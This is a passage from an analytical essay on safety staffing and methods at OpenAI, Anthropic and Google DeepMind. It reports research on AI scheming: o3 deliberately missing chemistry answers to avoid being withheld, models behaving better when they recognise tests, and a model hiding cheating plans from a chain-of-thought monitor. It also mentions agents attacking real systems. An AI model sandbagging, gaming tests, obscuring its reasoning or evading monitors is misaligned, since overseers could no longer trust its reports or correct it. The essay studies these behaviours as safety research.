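| Alignment | Helping to train models that "align with human values" | Training methods |
| Model policy | The model spec, OpenAI's written rules for how models should behave | Training methods, since the rules guide training |
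| Other teams | Investigations | Monitoring |

OpenAI may have an interpretability team even though Kolter didn't list one. He was outlining the organisation for a court, and interpretability researchers could work in the alignment group or in a research team outside the 200 people he cited. OpenAI had published interpretability research only six months earlier.

Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate of 16 people working on AGI safety in August 2024 leaves out work on models that customers already use. Most of Kolter's groups do some of that work, so his figure of 200 does not show that the staff had grown twelvefold.

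Kolter also testified that the board's safety committee, which he chairs, had delayed model releases. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that has followed OpenAI's restructuring, calls this limited evidence that the nonprofit that controls OpenAI is doing its job. For safety staff, this means that at least some evaluation results could change a launch date.

### Teaching a model the rules

OpenAI's main training method for safety since 2024 has been deliberative alignment. Guan, Joglekar and colleagues introduced it that December in *Deliberative Alignment*, a paper about the company's o-series of reasoning models. The method teaches a model the text of the safety rules and how to apply them. Earlier methods used rules to produce or judge training examples, but the model was trained only on the examples and had to infer the rules from them.

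The training has two stages. The researchers start from a reasoning model that they have trained to be helpful but not to be safe:

1. They give the model a prompt, such as a request for help with a crime, together with the relevant part of OpenAI's safety rules. The model reasons about how the rules apply and then answers.
2. A second model, which can also see the rules, grades the results, and the researchers keep the good ones.
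3. They delete the rules from the prompts and train the model to reproduce the reasoning and the answer anyway. To do this it has to remember the rules.
4. They continue with reinforcement learning. The grader still sees the rules and scores the model's answers, but it no longer sees the reasoning.

In one of the paper's examples, a user encodes a request to disguise it. The model decodes it, identifies that the user wants to avoid the police, recalls the rule that applies and refuses. A model that had only learned which requests look harmful might have missed this one. The researchers found that the method made models harder to trick and less likely to refuse harmless requests, although improving one usually worsens the other.

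Like Constitutional AI, the method needs few people per training example, because nobody has to write or rate individual answers. It does need people who can write good rules, so the model policy team is part of the training work even if none of its members trains a model. The rules have to cover the case at hand or be general enough for the model to extend them.

Guan and her co-authors hid the reasoning from the grader in the last step so that the model would not learn to write deceptive reasoning. But step 3 trains the reasoning directly, by having the model imitate approved examples. The risk of deception is smaller there because the model isn't being trained to get a high score. Still, if a monitor later finds the right rule cited in the model's reasoning, that doesn't establish that the rule decided the answer.

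### Training against scheming

In September 2025, OpenAI and the outside testers at Apollo Research tried the method on a harder problem, scheming, which means secretly pursuing an aim that the developers did not intend. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues described the experiment in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. Because nobody can measure a hidden aim directly, they measured covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters for its task.

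For example, OpenAI's o3 was preparing for a chemistry test when it came across a document saying that OpenAI would not release models that scored too well. It reasoned that it should get some answers wrong, and did so. A model that was bad at chemistry could have got the same score, so the researchers needed o3's written reasoning to tell that its mistakes were deliberate.

Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research wrote a short set of principles against scheming. Under these principles, a model should take no covert actions, share its reasoning and intentions with people, and report conflicts between its instructions instead of settling them secretly. The researchers trained o3 and the smaller o4-mini to reason from the principles, then tested both on 26 evaluations unlike those used in training, covering more than 180 situations.

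| Model | Covert actions before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |

This is roughly a thirtyfold reduction on unfamiliar tests, a strong result for a training method. The training also largely stopped a model from pursuing a hidden goal that the researchers had planted in it. But some serious failures remained, and further attempts to provoke misbehaviour revealed more.

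The larger problem is that the trained models more often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. To find out whether this affected their behavior, the researchers varied how far the reasoning treated a situation as a test. The models acted covertly less often when their reasoning treated the situation as a test and more often when it treated the situation as real use. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the models getting better at recognizing tests.

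Some arithmetic gives an idea of how large that part could be. Let a be the share of situations that a model recognises as tests:

measured rate = a × (rate when it recognises a test) + (1 − a) × (rate when it doesn't)

If o3 never acts covertly when it recognises a test, better recognition alone could explain the drop from 13% to 0.4% only if o3 went from recognising no tests to recognising about 97% of them. That seems too extreme to be the whole explanation. But if, as a hypothetical example, the trained model recognised 90% of tests and acted covertly in 4% of the other cases, the measured rate would also be 0.4%, while the rate in real use, where there are no tests to recognise, would be 4%. The training would still have helped a good deal, but much less than the table suggests.

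The study needed training staff to change the model, evaluators to build situations new to the model, and outsiders to look for failures, so it doesn't fit under a single kind of work. Some of the people who did it worked for Apollo.

### Reading the reasoning

Both projects depended on a human-readable chain of thought. OpenAI had tested how useful that is a few months earlier. In March 2025 Baker, Huizinga and colleagues published *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, about a reasoning model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. It sometimes made the tests pass without writing a working program, and this was often explicit in its chain of thought.

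The researchers had GPT-4o, a weaker model, look for this cheating. It caught about 60% of it when it could see only the stronger model's actions, and about 95% when it could also read the chain of thought. A weaker model could thus supervise a stronger one, as scalable oversight requires.

The obvious next step was to use the monitor in training and penalise the model whenever its reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. The researchers tried this, and the model learned to keep cheating while leaving the plan out of its reasoning. A made-up example shows why this is worse than it looks:

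| | Runs with cheating, out of 1,000 | Caught by the monitor | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training against the monitor | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| After | 60 | 12 | 48 |

Cheating fell by 40%, but managers who saw only the middle column would think it had fallen by almost 90%. Nearly ten times as many cases now go unnoticed. Baker and colleagues concluded that developers should probably not train directly on the chain of thought at all, even though this means tolerating things they dislike in a model's reasoning.

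People from several parts of the company wrote this paper. Melody Guan was also the first author of *Deliberative Alignment*, Leo Gao had led the work on GPT-4's autoencoder, and Mądry still did some safety research after he was removed as head of Preparedness in July 2024.

OpenAI had difficulty following the advice. On 7 May 2026 it published an account of how it had accidentally graded some models' reasoning. *AI News*, a post on a community site, lists the affected models as GPT-5.4 Thinking and several of the Instant and mini models between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4. OpenAI asked three outside groups, Redwood Research, Apollo and METR, to review its analysis, and it expanded the automated system that looks for such mistakes. A company that relies on monitoring its models' reasoning evidently needs staff to check its training code, and their work would be hard to classify as training methods,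 evaluations or interpretability.

OpenAI also had more encouraging results in 2026. Its research index lists a study in which it monitored its own coding agents at work to look for misaligned behaviour. It also lists a test called CoT-Control, in which reasoning models struggled to control what they wrote in their chains of thought, which suggests they can't easily hide a plan there.

But a model can also solve a problem without writing down the steps, and CoT-Control does not protect against that. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Monitoring reasoning is the method of checking models that OpenAI has done most to develop. The company said in November that during training, and again before deployment, it now measures how reliably monitors can detect a model's mistakes and unsafe behaviour.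 It monitors every internal use of its frontier models that involves tools.

### A smaller line of interpretability

When a model's written reasoning leaves something out, researchers have to look at its activations. In 2025, OpenAI published two notable papers on this, both involving former members of the Superalignment team.

The first, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, came out in June. Other researchers had found that a model trained on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, can start behaving badly on unrelated subjects. To find out why, the OpenAI group ran a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o's activations before and after such training and looked for the features that had become more active. One, which they called a "toxic persona" feature, responded to text in the voice of morally dubious characters.

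Strengthening the feature made a normal model misbehave, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better. The bad examples had apparently taught the model to play a certain kind of character as well as to write bad code. Further training on a few hundred good examples restored normal behaviour. Google DeepMind had stepped back from sparse autoencoders three months earlier, but the OpenAI group used them to find a cause that nobody had thought to label in advance, which a probe can't easily do.

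The second paper, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, by Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, appeared in November. The researchers trained their own small models instead of explaining an existing one. Nearly all the weights in these models are zero, so each unit connects to only a few others. The researchers then removed everything that a model did not need for a simple task. One task was to close quoted text in a program with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. A few units do this. Some detect the opening mark and record whether it is single or double, and a later step copies that information to the end of the text.

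These circuits were about sixteen times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. But models of this type need far more computing power than ordinary ones of the same ability, and those in the paper were tiny by current standards. The work is basic research with no immediate use in ChatGPT, which is some evidence that OpenAI still allowed such research at the end of 2025.

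The two papers have about fourteen authors between them, but that count overstates the size of OpenAI's interpretability team. Bowen Baker, a co-author of the second, had led the work on monitoring. Johannes Heidecke and Tejal Patwardhan, co-authors of the first, had management jobs in safety systems and Preparedness. A core group of five to ten people could have produced both papers, which would be well below the 18 people on Anthropic's team in mid-2024. This estimate is only an inference from published work, and it could be too low if OpenAI keeps some of its interpretability research private.

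Some evidence suggests that OpenAI held back other kinds of safety research. Kokotajlo told Goldman in 2024 about a "chilling effect" on people who tried to publish about the risks of AGI, and Brundage gave limits on publishing as one reason for leaving. But both worked on policy, and a policy paper is more likely to embarrass the company than a technical paper on a topic such as quotation marks.

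### Safety under a research executive

In July 2026 OpenAI merged its safety and research teams under Mia Glaese, who had been its head of alignment. Heidecke, who had run safety systems since 2024, left. Saachi Jain replaced him temporarily and reported to Glaese. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) describes this as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research lead.

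Mark Chen, the chief research officer, explained the change in a memo to staff. He said OpenAI faced "bigger coordination challenges around safety" than ever before because it was training models much faster and had shortened its release cycles, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* reported that he also said safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches.

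The methods OpenAI relies on support Chen's argument. Deliberative alignment is part of a model's training, and a single badly designed reward can make the chain of thought unreliable for everyone who monitors it. Safety staff who get involved only after training can't fix problems with either. The Superalignment team had also been a separate unit with its own leaders, but it still didn't get the computing power it asked for.

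The drawback is that the person responsible for safety now also answers for research, which is under pressure to produce the next model. If an evaluator thinks a training run should stop, the disagreement may go no higher than Glaese. Chen gives the faster pace as a reason to coordinate better, but it could equally have been a reason to give safety staff more independence from the people setting that pace.

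Glaese, Jain and Heidecke all co-wrote *Deliberative Alignment*, so leadership of OpenAI's safety organisation passed from one specialist in training methods to two others. This succession is a better clue to the company's preferences than the name of any team.

Agarwal and Achiam also left, both in July, and the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, followed in August. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) also cites a Wired report that the teams responsible for aligning the strongest models were going through a messy reorganisation. At the time, OpenAI was also dealing with its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The number of researchers who changed jobs is not public.

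### A safety case for each training run

OpenAI's proposal of 28 September 2026 would give the merged organisation much more work. OpenAI would produce written evidence of safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, with a full safety case as "an aspirational north star". The proposal's guidelines cover technical safeguards, day-to-day operations and the investigation of misalignment incidents.

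The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* sets out the details. Many of them follow from the experiments of the previous two years:

| Guideline | The problem it addresses | Who would have to do the work |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the training tasks, using AI agents and manual review, and penalise attempts to exploit them | Models learn to cheat when cheating earns a reward | Training staff |
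| Track how often a model recognises a test, and stop if the rate passes a set limit | A model may behave well only because it has noticed the test | Evaluators |
| Never show the chain of thought to automated graders | Models learn to hide their plans | Training staff |
| Attack the sandboxes with unfinished versions of the new model | The model may be able to escape | Security staff and evaluators |
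| Keep records of what agents did in storage that nobody can alter | Missing or edited evidence | Investigators |
| Monitor agents live, alert a person on call and pause the run automatically | Harm may happen before anyone reads the records | Monitoring staff |

The limit on test recognition responds to the problem in the Apollo study, but the right limit is hard to choose. If developers stop a run because the model mentions tests too often, they have a reason to train it to mention them less. That training would repeat, in a new form, the mistake Baker and colleagues had warned about, because the model might keep recognising tests without writing that it does.

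Live monitoring may need the most people. OpenAI wants a monitor with high recall, meaning one that misses very little, and such monitors usually raise many false alarms. If agents in a training run carried out a million tasks a day, ten of them dangerous, a monitor that caught nearly all ten but also flagged one harmless task in a thousand would raise about 1,000 false alarms a day. Checking them at five minutes each would take 83 hours, a full day's work for about ten people. OpenAI could have another model sort the alarms first, but that model might dismiss some of the dangerous tasks. Someone would also have to decide which alarms are serious enough to pause the run, since OpenAI could not pause it for every one.

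The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to the use of finished models inside or outside the company. As the Indian Express describes them, none requires anyone to examine a model's internal computations. An interpretability team could add such evidence to a safety case, for instance by checking whether a model has recognised a test without mentioning it, as Anthropic's researchers did with Claude. OpenAI may get some of this evidence through its agreement with the interpretability startup Goodfire, signed in November.

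By 18 November OpenAI had introduced safety cases and was asking for stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It also trains its frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. The Safety Advisory Group may review the resulting decisions, and Kolter's committee oversees them. But the staff who write a safety case now have the same boss as the researchers who want the training run to continue. In aviation and nuclear power, which OpenAI takes as its model, the company writes the case and an outside regulator decides whether to accept it.

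## Safety staffing in 2026: the counts, who decides, and what the incidents changed

Outsiders have tried at least twice to count safety staff across several frontier AI companies. One count was 85 people at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Another was reportedly 373 at those three companies and xAI. Most of the gap comes from what each count includes.

### Eighty-five or 373

The figure of 373 comes second-hand from an unsigned news summary, Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, which attributes it to Olson's Bloomberg column of March 2026. The summary compares it with a combined workforce of more than 11,000, which gives about 3.4%. According to Mentat, Olson doesn't say in the column how she counted or what she treated as a safety job.

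Mentat also mentions about 200 safety staff at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, but doesn't say whether these figures come from Olson. If they do, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have about 170 between them. Subtracting the 30 to 50 people that Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team (ASAT) reported in 2024 would leave Anthropic with 120 to 140. This estimate is plausible, but it combines figures from different years that may define safety differently.

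The lower total comes from *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, which lists 40 full-time equivalents at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. (Two people who each spend half their time on safety count as one.) Its author looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles, research agendas and published work, then made what he called "an intuitive guess". He included teams that work full-time on technical safety or interpretability.

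The two counts differ more because of their definitions than because of the six months or so between them. The figure of 15 for OpenAI is close to Daniel Kokotajlo's 2024 estimate of 16, while Zico Kolter's figure of about 200 covers a much wider group. The analysis found that the number of people in technical AI safety was growing by about 21% a year, and at that rate 85 would have become only about 94 by March 2026.

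A reader said the numbers for Anthropic and Google DeepMind looked small. The author agreed that he might be underestimating them because they were growing so fast, and added that his method could miss many staff who work on safety only some of the time. Another reader noticed that his estimates for past years had risen since an earlier edition, and suggested that the new estimates might also be 50% to 100% too low.

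The author instead attributed the rise to adding more organisations and to a new model, which assumed that each organisation had always employed as many safety staff as it did in 2025. Under that assumption, Google DeepMind had 30 safety staff in 2010, six years before it had an AGI safety team. But even if the reader was right and the true number was double, the three companies would have had 170 people, less than half of Olson's total.

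The figure of 40 for Anthropic looks especially low. Its interpretability team was aiming for at least 25 people in 2024, which would leave only about 15 for all its other safety work. The analysis also gives each organisation a single category, so it counts all 40 as interpretability staff. That is a third of the 122 interpretability workers it counts across the field, although many of Anthropic's safety staff do other work.

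Rohin Shah, who leads ASAT, guessed in early 2025 that Anthropic's safety team was substantially larger than his own. He thought OpenAI's had probably been about the same size as his before people started to leave. He works for a competitor and gave no numbers, but he knows the field well. His guess also suggests that 40 is too low for Anthropic.

### What each company's number covers

The best available figures come from different years and cover different kinds of teams:

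| Company | Latest total | Teams it covers | Evidence for each kind of work | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 200 | Safety systems, Preparedness, alignment, model policy, investigations | Training methods: not published. Evaluations: not published. Interpretability: not published; authorship suggests five to ten people in 2025 | May 2026 | Kolter's testimony |
| Google DeepMind | 30 to 50 | ASAT only, so not Gemini Safety or product safety | Training methods: not published. Evaluations: not published. Interpretability: not published | August 2024 | The team's own account |
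| Anthropic | Not published; an outside guess of 40 | Full-time technical safety and interpretability teams | Training methods: not published. Evaluations: not published. Interpretability: 18 in June 2024 | 2025 | *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* |

Ranking the companies by the second column would be a mistake, because OpenAI's total includes people who write rules for ChatGPT and investigate misuse, while Google DeepMind's leaves out their closest counterparts. ASAT's range is also more than two years old, and much of Google DeepMind's frontier safety work has since spread to other Google teams.

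Percentages are also hard to interpret because they depend on how fast the rest of the company is hiring. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026).

Many of the new jobs were in sales. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, found that sales and related roles grew from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's openings in a year, and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. Between May and September 2026, Anthropic alone added about 2,300 people. Adding them to Olson's 11,000 while keeping the number of safety staff the same would lower her safety share from 3.4% to 2.8%.

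A low percentage of safety staff may also mean less at a company where people outside the safety teams worry about safety. Nolan reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026) that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, and that the company had a safety team before it had a product. Former employees and others close to Anthropic told her that it has at times struggled to keep this culture as it has grown. If they are right, Anthropic has lost some informal support for safety that headcounts don't measure.

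*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* estimates safety's share of the companies' research. Its author, Lennart Finke, warns at the top that his measurement is accurate but has only a dubious connection to what he wanted to know. The same is true of safety's share of employees.

### How ASAT chooses its projects

Executives largely control how many safety researchers a company employs, but they may have little say in what those researchers study. In early 2025 the members of ASAT mostly chose their own projects, much as DeepMind's Alignment Team had in 2022, and Shah was the person they had to convince. Frontier Safety assigned people to tasks somewhat more often.

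Shah said there was no clean answer to how the team set its priorities, because everyone's views and skills shaped them. He guessed that his own views drove roughly half of the result, through his formal authority, his success at persuading people, and their willingness to defer to him. He called this number "completely made up". Still, his account suggests that the division of the team's staff depended a good deal on its members' own interests, as in 2022.

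Shah himself preferred what he called "roofshots", simple, useful pieces of work that mainly require someone to see that they are needed and do them well. He expected a steady run of them to achieve more than "moonshots", which depend on a breakthrough. He counted ASAT's research on debate and its research on MONA each as a series of roofshots.

He also favoured research that Google DeepMind would eventually build into its models, and research that outsiders could hardly do because it needed the weights of the best models or a lot of computing power. He had once thought the team should work on whatever seemed most important, but he changed his mind because so much important work suited a frontier company and the alternatives didn't look much better. When someone on the team wanted to do important work of another kind, he was more likely to suggest doing it with outside researchers.

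The team's six goals for 2025 give some idea of the mix this produced:

- a public plan for AGI safety that went beyond the company's frontier safety policy
- safeguards against misuse, with a sketch of the argument that they would be enough
- more tests of stealth and of a model's reasoning about itself, and monitors for deception
- a close study of when a model's written reasoning stops being a reliable guide
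- a demonstration that debate beats strong alternatives on a realistic task
- safeguards that read a model's internals and outperform those that see only its behaviour, even if only on speed or cost

Shah expected the team to meet four or five of the goals, at least in spirit. Debate is a training method and tests for stealth are evaluations, but several of the goals involve monitoring. Shah said that more monitoring, especially of the chain of thought, was the biggest change from the team's earlier plans. The probes that now look for cyberattack requests in Gemini met the last goal on cost. In July 2026 the team was still working on unpublished debate experiments, so it had not yet shown publicly that it had met the debate goal.

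What the team lacked was people. None of its projects was short of computing power, and Shah estimated that a given percentage increase in staff would be about ten times as valuable as the same percentage increase in computing power. One simple formula with this property is

output = people^0.91 × computing power^0.09

because the first exponent is about ten times the second. In a team of 40, hiring eight people (20%) would then raise output by 18%, while 20% more computing power would raise it by less than 2%. The formula is only an illustration, and Shah limited his estimate to increases of up to 25%. If a team grows much faster than that, he warned, an extra person can do more harm than good.

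Unlike ASAT, OpenAI's Superalignment team was short of chips, according to its members. Headcount was therefore a fair measure of ASAT's capacity in 2025, but it would have overstated Superalignment's in 2024.

### When implementation is the bottleneck

In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded on 4 December 2025, Shah was more precise about which people he needed. He said that ASAT had plenty of ideas and knew what it had to do, and that the hard part was getting the ideas into Gemini.

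Google has to produce a single set of weights for Gemini and run it on a single system. The result must meet perhaps a hundred requirements, such as following instructions, speaking many languages and answering quickly. A change meant to make the model safer can unexpectedly make it worse in several other ways. Someone has to check for this before the change goes in, so the company can make only a few safety changes at a time.

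Shah concluded that outsiders should think of a frontier company as apathetic rather than hostile, though he believes the companies do care. He said outsiders should explain exactly what the company needs to do and show that doing it won't damage anything else the company wants. He added that filters outside the model are much easier to change than the weights. The Gemini probes fit this pattern because they leave the weights unchanged.

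ASAT therefore needed more people who wanted to "do the obvious thing and land it" and fewer who wanted to find the ideal method and write a paper about it. That meant more software engineering relative to machine learning research. Research skills still mattered, because someone has to test whether a safeguard works without tuning it to the test.

This probably also reduces the freedom that ASAT's researchers had in early 2025. A researcher who wants to study debate has to persuade Shah and a few colleagues, but one who wants to change Gemini's training presumably also has to satisfy the people responsible for its speed, languages and much else.

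Shah also thought that safety advocates put too much emphasis on testing models before every release. In his view, capabilities improve smoothly enough that developers can predict roughly what the next model will be able to do. He would still test every model for its tendency to misbehave, which is less predictable because small changes late in training can have large effects on it. If he is right, the companies could move some evaluators from repeated capability tests to tests for misbehavior or to building safeguards. However, his argument depends on progress staying smooth, and he expects AI development to speed up greatly in calendar time if AI systems take over more of the research. Evaluators would then have less time between one dangerous level of capability and the next.

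He opposed binding safety commitments for a related reason. Researchers keep changing their minds about what helps. Two or three years earlier, some had wanted to add more alignment research to models' training text so that the models would be better at helping with it. Many now want to remove it because they fear that a model could learn from it to play a malicious AI or to get around the safeguards it describes. A company that had promised in 2023 to keep a fixed number of people adding such text would now be paying them to do something many researchers consider harmful.

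According to Wiblin's summary of the interview, Google DeepMind was hiring less than Anthropic or OpenAI at the time.

### The last word at Anthropic and OpenAI

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to have given a similar account of how its safety researchers choose projects, but the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale shows who controls the company. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) explains that the seven founders jointly own one special share with 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and that four of them can decide any ordinary question.

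Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses most of the company's board. thezvi notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and thinks it looks like a sound governance body but not an AI safety body. Shareholders don't vote on the size of the interpretability team. Under this structure, outside investors would find it very hard to make the founders cut the team, and nobody outside the company could easily make them enlarge it.

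The founders also have a commercial reason to build AI that speeds up AI research. In thezvi's reading, Anthropic told investors that this is its core business plan and that it will lose to its competitors if the plan fails. Such a company needs more safety work just when its best engineers are most valuable on other work.

Team leaders at Anthropic appear to have considerable freedom to set priorities. In a December 2026 statement on interpretability, Jack Lindsey described the change of priorities as the team's own decision, though the company's recent incidents were part of the reason for it.

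At OpenAI, research executives set Superalignment's computing budget, and Mia Glaese now runs safety along with research. Outsiders can't easily tell whether individual researchers there have as much choice as ASAT's researchers did.

### Where people went after the incidents

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic attacked real computer systems, and the clearest effect on staffing was a move towards security. Anthropic reportedly transferred about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, which would be nearly 3% of its employees at the end of September. That is almost four times the number of people the field growth analysis had listed for all of Anthropic's technical safety research a year earlier.

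None of the three areas is a training method, an evaluation or interpretability. The transfer would appear as a huge increase in Anthropic's safety staff if the count included security, but not if it covered only alignment researchers. The transfer also suggests that the company saw access and containment as its immediate problem. It can move a product engineer to that kind of work fairly quickly, whereas training one to study a model's internals would take much longer.

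Shah's warning about fast growth applies here too. Existing security staff would have to explain their systems to 150 newcomers while dealing with the incidents, so the benefit might take months to appear. Some of the engineers may also return to product work once the urgent work is done.

The incidents also gave existing safety staff new work, such as the investigations by Anthropic's interpretability team and the safety cases at OpenAI. It is less clear whether the attack on Hugging Face led OpenAI to merge its safety and research teams. Both happened in July, but Mark Chen gave staff other reasons for the merger.

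Google DeepMind was already moving people from research towards implementation in December 2025, when Shah described the change, so the incidents can't have started it.

Some people left, including Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who resigned in September over safety concerns. On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, he joined more than 100 protesters outside its San Francisco headquarters. They wanted a ban on using AI systems to build more powerful ones without human involvement.

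Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who has since co-founded an organisation that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company "most likely" to get everyone killed. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company still wants to show AI can be careful and commercially successful.

Adler reports the opinions of people he knows, not the results of a survey. But Anthropic recruited most of its early staff from the community he describes. If many safety researchers in that community now see the company as a threat, it may have to hire more people who learn about safety on the job, and a headcount would not show that they started with less experience.

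### What a headcount leaves out

Outside researchers do some of the work that safety staff direct. About ten members of ASAT spent substantial time mentoring them, and over the year to early 2025 they supervised about 50 researchers, who produced around 25 papers. There were at least as many of these researchers as ASAT had members in 2024, though Shah did not say how long each of them worked.

AI systems also do a growing share of the work. Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, and in the third quarter the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day as in 2024, according to Mint. These figures come from a prospectus written to attract investors, and more code is not the same as more progress. Even if engineers really could write the same useful code 45 times faster, safety research would speed up by much less, because much of it isn't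 coding. If coding used to take up a share f of a project's time and the rest takes as long as before, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / 45)

A project that was 30% coding would go about 1.4 times faster, and one that was 80% coding about 4.6 times faster. Shah's account of Gemini suggests that checking a change for side effects is often the slow part. Unless AI systems can also do this checking, ten engineers on such projects will not do the work of 450.

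Anthropic has also tried to automate alignment research. In August 2026 it reportedly set automated alignment researchers to work on ten target failures, with 28 human researchers working on seven of them. If each person took one failure, that is an average of four people per failure. Comparing the human and AI results is a fair way to estimate how many people an AI agent can replace only if both groups have the same time, computing power and information. The comparison also leaves out choosing the failure and deciding what would count as fixing it, which can be the hardest parts of alignment research.

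Shah expects AI systems to speed up safety research about as much as they speed up research on making models more capable. Most practical alignment work involves finding what goes wrong with current models, forecasting what will go wrong with the next few, and running ordinary machine learning experiments to fix it. He thinks the two kinds of research still differ in ways that matter for automation, but that the differences will shrink as AI systems become good enough to do research on their own. For safety research to speed up that much, the company would also have to be willing to devote the necessary computing power to it.

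In *AI #194* (November 2026), thezvi mentioned a finding that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks, but he gave no details in that passage. If the finding holds up, OpenAI currently needs more people in safety than in other research to get the same benefit from its models.

Automated researchers would also undermine Shah's ten-to-one estimate. In early 2025, more computing power did little for ASAT because the team had too few people to use it. If agents can run useful experiments without close supervision, computing power can substitute for some of the missing staff, and a team of 20 with a large allocation might do more than a team of 60 with a small one. Anthropic has about $900 billion in long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing, but it doesn't publish how much of that computing its safety teams will get.
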